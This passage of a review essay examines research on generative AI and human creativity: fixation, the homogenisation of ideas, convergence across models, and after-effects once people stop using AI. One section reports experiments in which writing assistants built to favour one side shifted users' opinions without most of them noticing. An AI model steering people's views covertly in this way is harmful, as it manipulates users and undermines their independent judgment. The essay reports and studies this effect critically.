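*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* offers the strongest experimental evidence for that view. In its experiment, 192 students, 84 of them studying design, sketched rough ideas for a poster promoting a rural county in China and then produced the finished poster. They were randomly assigned to groups that could use an AI image generator for the sketches, the finished poster, both or neither. Three professional designers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the work.

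Using AI for the sketches raised their novelty by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale in one group and by 0.8 in the other. These gains are large relative to the average score of 1.7 across all the students. Design students and the others benefited about equally, though both took longer over their sketches. The paper's explanation is that AI reduces fixation because it makes many alternatives easy to produce and because people are less attached to a sketch that took them little effort.

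But the raters judged what each student and the AI had made together. A more novel sketch may therefore contain the AI's idea rather than show that the student thought more widely, as with the longer lists in the brainstorming experiment. Most students also took only one design to the next stage, so the ratings don't measure how many alternatives they had in mind.

At the second stage, design students who used AI took 57% longer to finish their posters, which were no more creative than those of design students without it. The paper attributes this to their training, which had given them settled ways of producing a poster. The AI's output did not fit these methods, so they spent the extra time on revisions. If so, their own habits held them back. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer AI tool also found more creative early ideas but slower finishing.

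Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that short-term AI use did not broadly change participants' creative thinking, but people new to AI improved at divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) relative to those who had used it before. Cristofaro and Giardino's *Human–AI synergy* reports much larger benefits, but its figures deserve little weight. In their experiment, product developers who used ChatGPT moderately reportedly produced 12.3 ideas on average, compared with 7.2 for heavy users and 3.1 for those without AI. Some of the paper's numbers must be wrong, because the printed averages and spreads would give test statistics more than 20 times as large as the ones it reports.

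*Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool meant to counter fixation, reports in its literature review that experiments on AI and design fixation contradict each other. Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers assess different things. AI tends to look helpful when they assess everything the person and the AI produced together, and neutral or harmful when they assess only what the person contributed.

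### What students notice

Zhang, Sun and An (2025), in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency*, observed 22 students on a design history course during three debates over four weeks. Each team of five could use ChatGPT on one laptop. In an interview afterwards, one student said that once a team had built on the AI's framework, its members often felt that their theory was "already complete" and subconsciously resisted new ideas, even potentially valuable ones. This resembles the furniture manager's experience, except that the students seem to have stopped wanting alternatives rather than become unable to think of them.

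Other students said the AI got them thinking. When nobody had anything to say, its text gave them something to react to, and even absurd arguments could restart the conversation. The study had no teams without AI, so it can't show whether the students would have settled on a framework just as early by themselves, or how long the silences would have lasted.

People who feel that an AI's draft is steering their work may still change the draft. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking*, Akgun and Toker (2026) surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. They asked how far the AI's draft set the direction of the students' work and limited its originality, and how much the students transformed the draft and considered other approaches. Students who reported more influence from the draft also tended to report more transformation and consideration of alternatives (a correlation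 of about 0.5). Akgun and Toker suggest that both answers reflect how intensively someone works with the draft. But students who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks would produce the same pattern, and the study did not compare the answers with the students' work.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People often don't notice the influence of an AI writing assistant that favours one side of an issue. Tankelevitch and colleagues mention in their workshop synthesis that biased assistants can shift users' views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others used an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assisted writers' posts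 leaned towards the assistant's side, as did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same shift on other public issues, in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Suggestions that appeared as people typed changed their opinions more than similar arguments shown as fixed text, so reading the arguments can't fully explain the shift. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

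The experiments measured which side people favoured. This differs from fixation in the sense of blocked recall, because someone whose opinion has moved may still be able to argue for the other side. Participants may have come to believe arguments they had helped to write, which could also happen to a student assigned one side of an essay question. The researchers built their assistants to push consistently in one direction, so an ordinary chatbot that gives both sides would probably have less effect. Participants also gave their opinions soon after writing, when the suggested arguments were still fresh in their minds.

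## Do people who use AI end up with more similar ideas?

To test whether AI makes people's ideas more similar, researchers give many people the same task, some with AI and some without, and compare how varied each group's results are.

### Two ways to measure variety

One method is to sort the ideas into kinds and count them. Suppose the managers of ten furniture companies each propose a strategy. If six of them want to move upmarket and the other four each have a plan of their own, the industry has five different strategies. But five overstates the variety, because most of the managers are doing the same thing. Researchers therefore calculate an effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict which idea a randomly chosen person has. If *p* is the share of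 people who have a given idea, and the sum runs over all the ideas, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

If ten people each have a different idea, each idea has a share of 0.1, the entropy is ln 10 and the effective number of ideas is 10. If six of them share one idea and the other four each have their own, the entropy falls to −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.23, and the effective number falls to about 3.4.

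Someone still has to decide which ideas count as the same. Raising prices and opening a showroom in the capital could be two strategies or two parts of one. Most studies get around this with text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows tells researchers how alike the texts are:

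cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Researchers usually describe a whole group by averaging the similarity over every pair of texts, so ten texts give 45 pairs.

However, embeddings reflect length and formatting as well as ideas. In a pilot for a comparison of 105 language models, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that one model's answers looked the most unusual only because they were wordy and formatted differently. When it had to answer in one word, its choices were more conventional than most. Two texts on the same topic and in the same format can also score as similar while making different points.

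### What a group loses

Variety matters most when a group needs only one very good idea. Suppose a company asks ten employees for product ideas and can develop one of them. Without AI, the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, at 6.5. If AI raises the mean to 5.3 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.7, the expected best falls to 5.3 + 1.54 × 0.7, or about 6.4, even though the average idea is better.

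In this example, AI makes the company's best idea very slightly worse, but the effect is greater in larger groups. The best idea would be almost half a point worse with AI if the company had a hundred employees, and slightly better if it had three.

The calculation is about how much ideas vary in quality, whereas embeddings measure how much they vary in content, and ten very different ideas can all be mediocre. AI could also narrow the range of quality by improving the worst ideas and leaving the best alone, in which case the company would lose nothing. But similarity can hurt a group even if its best idea is as good as ever. If ten furniture makers all move upmarket, they will compete for the same wealthy customers, and if the plan is bad, they will all fail.

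### More alike, or less?

In an early experiment with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, access to AI-generated ideas raised the average rating of people's stories but made the stories more similar. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories, at first without knowing which writers had access to AI.

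Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable they seemed). Most of the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on a short creativity test beforehand. Those who had done best on the test wrote highly rated stories with or without AI. AI seems to have improved the weaker stories without harming the stronger ones, whereas in the product example the best idea got worse.

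To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the other stories in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity was 0.87 points higher for writers who could request one AI idea than for those working alone, and 0.72 points higher for writers who could request five. These differences are modest, though larger than the 100-point scale suggests, because the scores of people working alone spanned only 8.1 points. The stories of writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 gave different writers related ideas and the writers kept parts of them. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

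None of the writers could have noticed this from their own work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes another 2024 experiment, in which each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas but the group's ideas became more alike. This happened because ChatGPT had suggested similar ideas to different people. A manager who came up with more ideas this way would have good reason to feel that AI had broadened her thinking.

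Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite. They asked 844 volunteers, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals, to suggest creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Participants first ranked some example ideas. In the comparison condition, the examples were the six latest suggestions from earlier participants. In the other conditions, ChatGPT supplied a few or many of the examples. Each suggestion then became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

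When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's suggestions differed more from one another. On a scale where 0 means no difference between conditions and 1 means complete separation, the effect was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not. When only a few examples came from ChatGPT, there was little or no effect. The suggestions were no more creative in any condition, according to an automated scorer whose ratings closely track those of human judges.

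The chains suggest why variety increased. People's suggestions grew more alike as the chain went on when they saw only one another's ideas, but not when they also saw many AI ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that successive participants were settling on the same few themes, and that the AI ideas repeatedly disrupted this.

### What the combined results show

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support Doshi and Hauser's findings, but the evidence is limited. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53), but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (interval 0.40 to 1.33).

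The figure for diversity is based on only six comparisons from four studies, with two of the six from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The results also vary widely. Without the most extreme comparison, the estimated loss falls to 0.66 standard deviations. Holzner and colleagues did not include the diversity result from Ashkinaze and colleagues, although they use that experiment elsewhere in their review. Including it would presumably have made the loss smaller. One of the six comparisons also seems to come from a study that compared human stories with stories written by AI models alone, so it provides little evidence about people who use AI as an aid.

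The gap appears more consistently when the ideas come from AI alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets that compare ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4. The AI ideas were less varied in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. This wide range suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task and the measure. The results indicate what would happen if everyone copied an AI's answer word for word, which many people don't do.

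### What separates the studies

One difference between the studies is what people without AI were doing. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked alone and never saw one another's stories, so they couldn't influence one another. Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison group kept seeing other people's ideas and converged on them. AI may therefore reduce variety among people who would otherwise think independently and increase it among people who would otherwise copy one another. Furniture makers who already watch their rivals closely are probably somewhere in between.

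It also matters how many people get their ideas from the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Let *x* be the share of people who use the AI, and pick two people at random. Both work without AI with probability (1 − *x*)², both use it with probability *x*², and one of each turns up with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The average difference between two people's ideas is therefore:

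diversity = (1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*

Here *H* is the average difference between the ideas of two people without AI, *A* is the difference between two AI users, and *M* is the difference between an AI user and someone without AI. Suppose that *H* is 0.60 and *A* is only 0.40, but that AI users' ideas are quite unlike everyone else's, so that *M* is 0.70:

| Share of people using the AI | Diversity |
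|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.600 |
| 75% | 0.525 |
| 100% | 0.400 |

The first users of the AI add variety because they bring in ideas that nobody else has. As more people use it, those ideas become common and variety falls, slowly at first and then faster. This may partly explain why Ashkinaze and colleagues found a gain in variety, since their participants drew on both AI and human ideas. A company that tries out a chatbot with a few employees could see more variety, then lose it when everyone has access.

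Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that diversity generally fell as the share of AI users rose. They collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks under several conditions, always using the same Alibaba model. One task was to explain why the stars were disappearing one by one. People suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. The model's suggestions included a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of living organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

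The model's unedited answers, which stood in for people who simply copy, were the least varied. Answers were more varied when people edited the model's draft or had the model polish their own, but still less varied than those of people working alone. Quality rose in all three conditions. People who edited the model's draft saved time, while those who wrote their own draft first took about as long as people without AI, so someone in a hurry has little reason to write first.

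The result also depends on whether the person or the AI supplies the idea. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which people wrote metaphors with AI helping at different stages. Variety fell mostly when the AI came up with the ideas. When people generated the ideas themselves, the group still benefited from its members' differences. This fits the story experiment, in which GPT-4 supplied the starting idea and the writer did the rest.

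Experiments that allow only one exchange with the AI may overstate the loss of variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people moved further from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working with it, and recovered much, but not all, of the lost variety. According to *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people also came up with more varied ideas when an AI asked them questions than when it gave them suggestions all at once.

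The experiments also give everyone the same task in the same words. Real managers would tell the chatbot about their own customers, budgets and factories, which should make its answers differ more, though it's unclear how much. People had the AI or its ideas available while they worked, so these results don't show whether their ideas stay similar once the AI is gone.

### Do all models give the same answer?

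The industry might keep its variety if rival managers used different chatbots and those chatbots gave different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different chatbots often give similar answers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, models from the rival companies DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

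Jiang and colleagues call this the "Artificial Hivemind". In their main example, they asked AI models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map. The answers formed just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and also analysed 2,150 answers shared by the original researchers. Using three clustering methods, they found more than two groups in both sets. The flat map had hidden most of these groups, because two dimensions capture only 25 to 41% of the variation in the newer answers.

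They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%, so it barely counted as a second cluster. The remaining answers used many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a fire, a train or a glacier.

So Jiang and colleagues described the pattern wrongly, but the corrected description is no more reassuring. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an effective number of 6.2 metaphors in the newer answers, but much of that variety comes from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, slightly less variety than an even split between two metaphors. Time was an extreme example, however, with some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and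 colleagues tried.

Their more important objection concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which have a typical similarity of only about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, whoever writes them. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Their typical similarity is already 0.70 to 0.72, and many pass the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence:

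| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32%, depending on how the ideas are sorted |
| Same request, any ideas | 61% |

The 61% looks overwhelming compared with the first row, but it is 1.9 to 3.1 times the second row's figure, the rate expected from answers with different ideas. So some of the repetition is real, but far less than the original comparison implied. The 61% also comes from a setting designed to make answers more varied, so it probably isn't inflated.

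### Are people any more varied?

Neither team compared the models' answers with human ones. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and most people today might do the same if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Parikh does compare models with people, though on a much simpler task. Each of the 105 models received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and was asked for one-word replies. These can be matched exactly, which avoids the problem with embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers, while 31% of people in an earlier survey named it first. In 18 of the 20 categories with survey data, the most common answer was more dominant among the models than among people. Where full survey data existed, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models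 and 8.9 for people.

When models didn't give the usual answer, they tended to give the same alternative. Their usual condiment was ketchup, and 91% of the other answers were mustard. Someone who rejects one chatbot's first suggestion and asks another may therefore get the same second suggestion as others who do this.

The human answers came from American students in about 2004, who had listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. Students are a fairly narrow group, so the public might be more varied still. But when asked for a country, the students varied less than the models: 66% of them named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. People answer partly from where they live, so a group from one place can give a narrower range of answers than the models. Naming a tree also doesn't have much in common with planning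 a business, for which people draw on what they know about their own customers.

The uniformity seems to arise largely in training. De Freitas and colleagues attribute conventional answers partly to training on people's ratings, but Parikh's results point to an earlier stage. In a few open models with published copies from each stage of training, the biggest move towards the common answers came from training on examples of good replies, before any training on ratings. In one large model, this stage raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%, and later training raised it only to 57%. Some of the jump to 54% reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Before this stage, the model already favoured the common answer over its main rivals in 68% of the categories, so the examples seem to have strengthened an existing preference.

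Similar models are therefore a plausible cause of similar human ideas. The story experiment supports this link, because the writers' stories moved towards GPT-4's suggestions. But similar models can't be the whole cause, because Ashkinaze and colleagues also used an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and it made people's ideas more varied.

### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects, much like the participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, and answered the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues. Patel and colleagues used cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) to measure how far apart models from different companies were within each period.

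On the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each company, and both trends were downward every time.

The evidence that answers became more alike looks solid for these models and prompts, but its meaning is less clear. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model to each prompt and embedded each list of uses as a single text. If companies have come to favour similar lengths and layouts, their models' lists would look more alike even if the uses on them were as varied as before. They mention that length and structure still need to be checked. The larger fall in variety also comes from the narrower test, and the fall on everyday requests is so small that a user might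 never notice it.

Parikh's exact matching avoids the layout problem and gives a weaker result. Across six major companies, newer models gave more conventional answers, but the newer releases also included a different mix of small and large models. Once Parikh compared models of similar size, chance could easily explain the remaining trend. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had generally become more conventional, while several of the latest Claude models had become less so, which suggests that the companies' training choices matter more than the passage of time.

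### New ideas from AI itself

The world may not have fewer ideas even if people who use AI have fewer between them, because AI systems now produce new research results themselves, in mathematics among other fields. Even a system that always approached a problem in the same way could add an idea that no person had thought of. Agreement is also harmless when a question has a right answer that people can check, as when ten mathematicians adopt the same valid proof.

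AI may also help people find new ideas. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that after the release of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, creators who used such tools contributed novel ideas faster than those who did not. Early on, when the main tool was the commercial generator Midjourney, a small group supplied most of the new ideas. Later, they came from a broader group whose members changed more over time. The paper compares this to Go, in which human players discovered new strategies after the release of the AI system AlphaGo. But creators chose whether to use the image generators, and those who did may have been more inventive from the start. A community can also gain many new ideas while most of its members' work becomes more alike.

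A loss of variety within each field could, in theory, help people combine ideas from different fields. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI reduces specialist knowledge to a standard form that outsiders can use more easily. A furniture designer could then borrow a technique from packaging engineers without learning their jargon. Ghafouri expects this only if people question and rework what the AI gives them, and does not test the theory. The paper also raises the difficulty that breakthroughs tend to combine conventional material with a few unusual elements, which become harder to find as variety falls.

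So the reply answers the fear that AI will leave the world short of ideas, at least in fields where people can check new results. It is much less reassuring about groups that depend on their members thinking differently. If a chatbot invented a brilliant furniture strategy and gave it to all ten managers, the world would gain an idea, but the industry would go from ten strategies to one. Research has the same problem when nobody knows which approach will work. Ten laboratories that take their hypotheses from the same system may all test versions of a single hypothesis, and if it is wrong, none of them will have tried anything else.

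## Does the effect on ideas last after people stop using AI?

Suppose the chatbot that gave ten furniture managers the same plan goes offline, and each manager has to write next year's strategy alone. If their plans matched only because the chatbot supplied the ideas, the new plans should differ as much as if nobody had ever used it. The plans will stay similar if the managers have come to think alike. Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports that researchers worry about AI homogenising cognition as well as culture.

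### Recovery, persistence or growth

After people stop using AI, they might soon recover and become indistinguishable from people who never used it. A gap between the two groups could also persist long afterwards. The gap could also grow with use, so that it is larger after a year of using AI than after a week.

To tell these apart, researchers have to test people without AI at least twice, soon after they lose it and again later. They also have to include people who used it for different lengths of time. The invented figures below show how much more similar former users' ideas might be than never-users' ideas, on a 100-point scale:

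| Course | One week of use, tested the next day | One week of use, tested a month later | Ten weeks of use, tested a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Growth | 6 | 6 | 15 |

A gap that has widened over a year of AI use might still fade once people stop. The quality of people's ideas may also change differently from their variety. For example, the managers could write plans that are as good as ever but all the same.

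### A week with ChatGPT and a month without

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested people twice after removing the AI. They randomly assigned 61 university students either to use GPT-4 for five days (31 students) or to work alone throughout (30 students). Everyone worked unaided on day 1, before the GPT-4 group got access, and on day 7, after it lost access. Each day, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen or a brick. They also solved a product problem with no time limit, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. About a month later, they listed uses for a sponge. The paper gives the number of tasks as 16 in one place and 15 in another. The students produced 3,302 ideas and 427 solutions in total.

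Raters who did not know which students had used ChatGPT scored the work. To measure similarity, Liu and colleagues turned the answers into embeddings with a model called Sentence-BERT and calculated the cosine similarity between them. The results for the object task were:

| | Novelty: no ChatGPT | Novelty: ChatGPT group | Similarity: no ChatGPT | Similarity: ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
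| Day 1, everyone unaided | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 21.9 | 39.7 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, everyone unaided | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone unaided | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

A student's novelty score is the sum of the scores for each use they listed, so longer lists tend to score higher. The day 30 scores are evidently on a different scale from the others.

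The gain from ChatGPT disappeared as soon as the students lost access to it. The ChatGPT group's novelty score fell from 39.8 on day 6 to 17.6 on day 7, but the students who had never had ChatGPT scored only 13.0 that day. The after-effect on quality was therefore about zero, or slightly positive. Former users also had higher average ratings on the day 7 product problem, and one table shows them significantly ahead on usefulness. According to the paper's text, the groups did not differ in creativity on day 30, but the same table shows former users ahead on novelty (p = 0.038). None of this supports the abstract's claim that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". But with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed a moderate loss.

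The gap in similarity between the two groups' ideas averaged 0.13 while one group was using ChatGPT, shrank to 0.03 the next day and was 0.06 a month later. Liu and colleagues report that the 0.06 gap is statistically significant and conclude that homogenisation persisted.

That conclusion rests on one type of three-minute task, listing uses for a sponge. The students had practised the same kind of task every day for a week, so the result may show only that they kept a habit of listing uses in a certain way. On the product problem, which is closer to real work, the gap fell from about 0.11 during use to 0.02 on day 7, and nobody repeated that task on day 30. Oddly, the gap on the object task doubled between day 7 and day 30. An effect that grows while people are not using the AI fits none of the three courses, so some of the increase may be due to chance or something peculiar to sponges.

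The significance test may also overstate the evidence. Thirty-one people form 465 pairs, but one student with a very typical list raises the similarity of 30 of those pairs. If the test treats the pairs as independent, it makes a chance result look less likely than it is. The paper does not explain whether the test accounts for this.

Former users' answers might also have looked more alike because they wrote more. On day 30 they named 5.4 kinds of use on average, compared with 4.3 for the others, although this difference was not significant. A longer list is more likely to include obvious uses that other people also name. Liu and colleagues found more shared strings of characters among former users' answers, but longer answers would raise that count as well. On a two-dimensional map of the answers, former users' lists were as spread out as the others' on day 7, but less so on day 30.

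Finally, the students went back to their normal lives between the two tests, and those who had spent a week with ChatGPT may have kept using it more than the others did. If so, the day 30 gap reflects recent use as well as the original five days. The study went viral with a claim of permanent harm, as the blogger birolbaskan notes in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, but a one-month follow-up can't show that.

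### Borrowed words

People may keep an AI's vocabulary without keeping its ideas. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began using more of the words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous".

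A later version of the paper adds a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Participants who had a brief conversation with a chatbot used its words as their own, even after an unrelated task had distracted them. This shows that a change can briefly outlast the conversation. The change in the podcasts lasted for a long time, but ChatGPT was still available during that period.

This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result. Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, and shared strings reflect only wording. If former users had picked up similar phrases from ChatGPT, their lists would score as more alike even if their ideas were as varied as everyone else's. Raters could test this by sorting the sponge ideas by hand and counting how many people had each one.

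### AI ideas and AI strategies

An AI can also give people a method for finding ideas, which they might keep using after they have forgotten any particular suggestion. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) compared giving people ideas with giving them a method, in a preregistered experiment with 460 people from the United States and Britain. Participants had two minutes to list creative uses for each of three objects, such as a tyre or a table. One randomly chosen group saw seven uses written by GPT-4o for each object. A second group saw seven strategies from GPT-4o, based on a brainstorming checklist called SCAMPER, and had to find uses themselves. A third group had no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without AI.

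Only the group that had received strategies did clearly worse than the group without AI in this final round. The table gives p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of help had the same effect:

| Comparison in the unaided round | Originality | Variety within each person's list |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies and no AI | lower with strategies (p = 0.009) | lower with strategies (p = 0.017) |
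| Direct ideas and no AI | no clear difference (p = 1.000) | no clear difference (p = 0.747) |
| Strategies and direct ideas | no clear difference (p = 0.126) | no clear difference (p = 0.348) |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that strategies can have a lasting effect that direct ideas do not. This conclusion is uncertain because the two groups with AI did not clearly differ from each other (bottom row). The direct-ideas group may have had a smaller loss of the same kind.

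The table shows lower variety within each person's list of ideas, which is a form of fixation. Kumar and colleagues also tested for homogenisation across people by repeatedly drawing seven ideas at random from different people in a group and measuring how much they differed. In the unaided round, the strategies group's ideas were more alike by this measure too. The researchers call this persistent homogenisation, but the groups had been about equally varied while the AI was available, so this effect appeared only after the AI was removed. The narrowing within each person's list is better evidence of persistence because it was already present during the assisted rounds.

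The most likely explanation is that people kept applying the strategies. Someone who has learned to ask what an object could replace may ask the same question about every new object and get similar answers each time. The strategies group's final ideas did tend to be closer to their own earlier ones, though this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The direct-ideas group had less to carry over, because a list of uses for a tyre is not much help with a bottle. These participants also seem to have preferred their own ideas, since the ones they submitted scored almost half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ones GPT-4o had shown them.

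The same preference makes the experiment a weak test of the effects of depending on AI for ideas, because people who ignore a chatbot's suggestions can't become reliant on them. Participants also had only six minutes of assisted work, followed by a one-minute game before the test. Even a real effect measured that soon could have faded within hours.

### One right answer

Kumar and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 640 people, on convergent thinking, which means narrowing many possibilities down to the best one. Participants saw three words and had a minute to find a fourth that goes with all of them, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". In three practice rounds, some people received GPT-4o's answer, some received words associated with each clue, and some worked alone. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone tried two more puzzles without help.

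People who had received answers did best during the practice rounds. In the unaided test, they were about as accurate as people who had worked alone, while people who had received guidance were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had worked alone (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Each puzzle had one right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people's ideas became more alike.

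People may score lower just after losing an AI without having become less able. They may be bored, or they may try less because the task now feels harder than it did with help. Boredom with the puzzles can't easily explain the result, because every group did the same number of them. The contrast with having help isn't a good explanation either. The people who had been given answers lost the more useful tool, so the contrast should have affected them more, yet they did not clearly do worse than people who had never had it.

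Tiredness is a more plausible explanation. Both the strategies and the guidance gave people more to read and think about than a plain answer, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have tired participants. People who had received guidance also found the final puzzles harder and lost more confidence in their creativity, which may have led them to give up sooner. A rest of an hour or a day before the test would help to separate tiredness from a lasting effect.

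Liu and colleagues' students did have a night's rest between their last session with ChatGPT and the unaided test. They had also received much more help than Kumar and colleagues' participants, so contrast should have affected them strongly. Yet their work was no worse than that of students who had never used ChatGPT. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rest was the reason.

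### A field experiment and a false report of it

Workplace experiments can show whether AI helps people on tasks that matter to them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, randomly gave ChatGPT accounts to half of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consulting firm in August 2023. About a week later, supervisors who did not know about the experiment rated each employee's creativity over that week. Employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and those without it averaged 3.05. Outside raters also judged every employee's written suggestions for protecting privacy at work. The ChatGPT group had a smaller advantage on this measure, scoring 3.11 for novelty compared with 2.78 for the other group.

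Sun and colleagues were particularly interested in metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking. They asked employees how often they did things like check whether their approach was working. They also asked about "cognitive job resources", such as access to useful information and the chance to switch between hard and easy tasks. ChatGPT raised these resources by about one point on a five-point scale among employees who scored high on metacognition, but by only about a quarter of a point among those who scored low, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

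Greater resources were associated with higher creativity, so the paper concludes that employees who monitor their thinking benefit more from AI. Its estimates support this for the outside raters' scores. For the supervisors' ratings, however, the total benefit, including the part through resources, hardly varied with metacognition. The employees also reported their metacognition at the end of the week, so using ChatGPT may have influenced their answers.

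Sun and colleagues tested the employees' creativity only while they had AI, and leave long-term effects to future research. They suggest that employees with strong metacognition might build on their early advantage, but they warn that employees whose creativity rises at first with AI's help might come to depend on it and learn less. These could be the same people, so an early gain doesn't show which will happen.

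*The Metacognitive Paradox of AI-Assisted Creativity* (2026), a preprint, misreports the experiment by Sun and colleagues. It describes the participants as 656 employees of an online education company and says their creativity fell below the control group's once they lost the AI. Sun and colleagues' published paper contains neither the company nor the decline. The preprint builds a theory to explain that decline, so the theory lacks its central evidence.

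It usefully distinguishes suppression from erosion. In suppression, people monitor their thinking less while they use AI but soon start again without it. In erosion, long use weakens their ability to monitor it. Both could produce the same low score on the first day without AI, but only suppression would disappear after a little unaided work.

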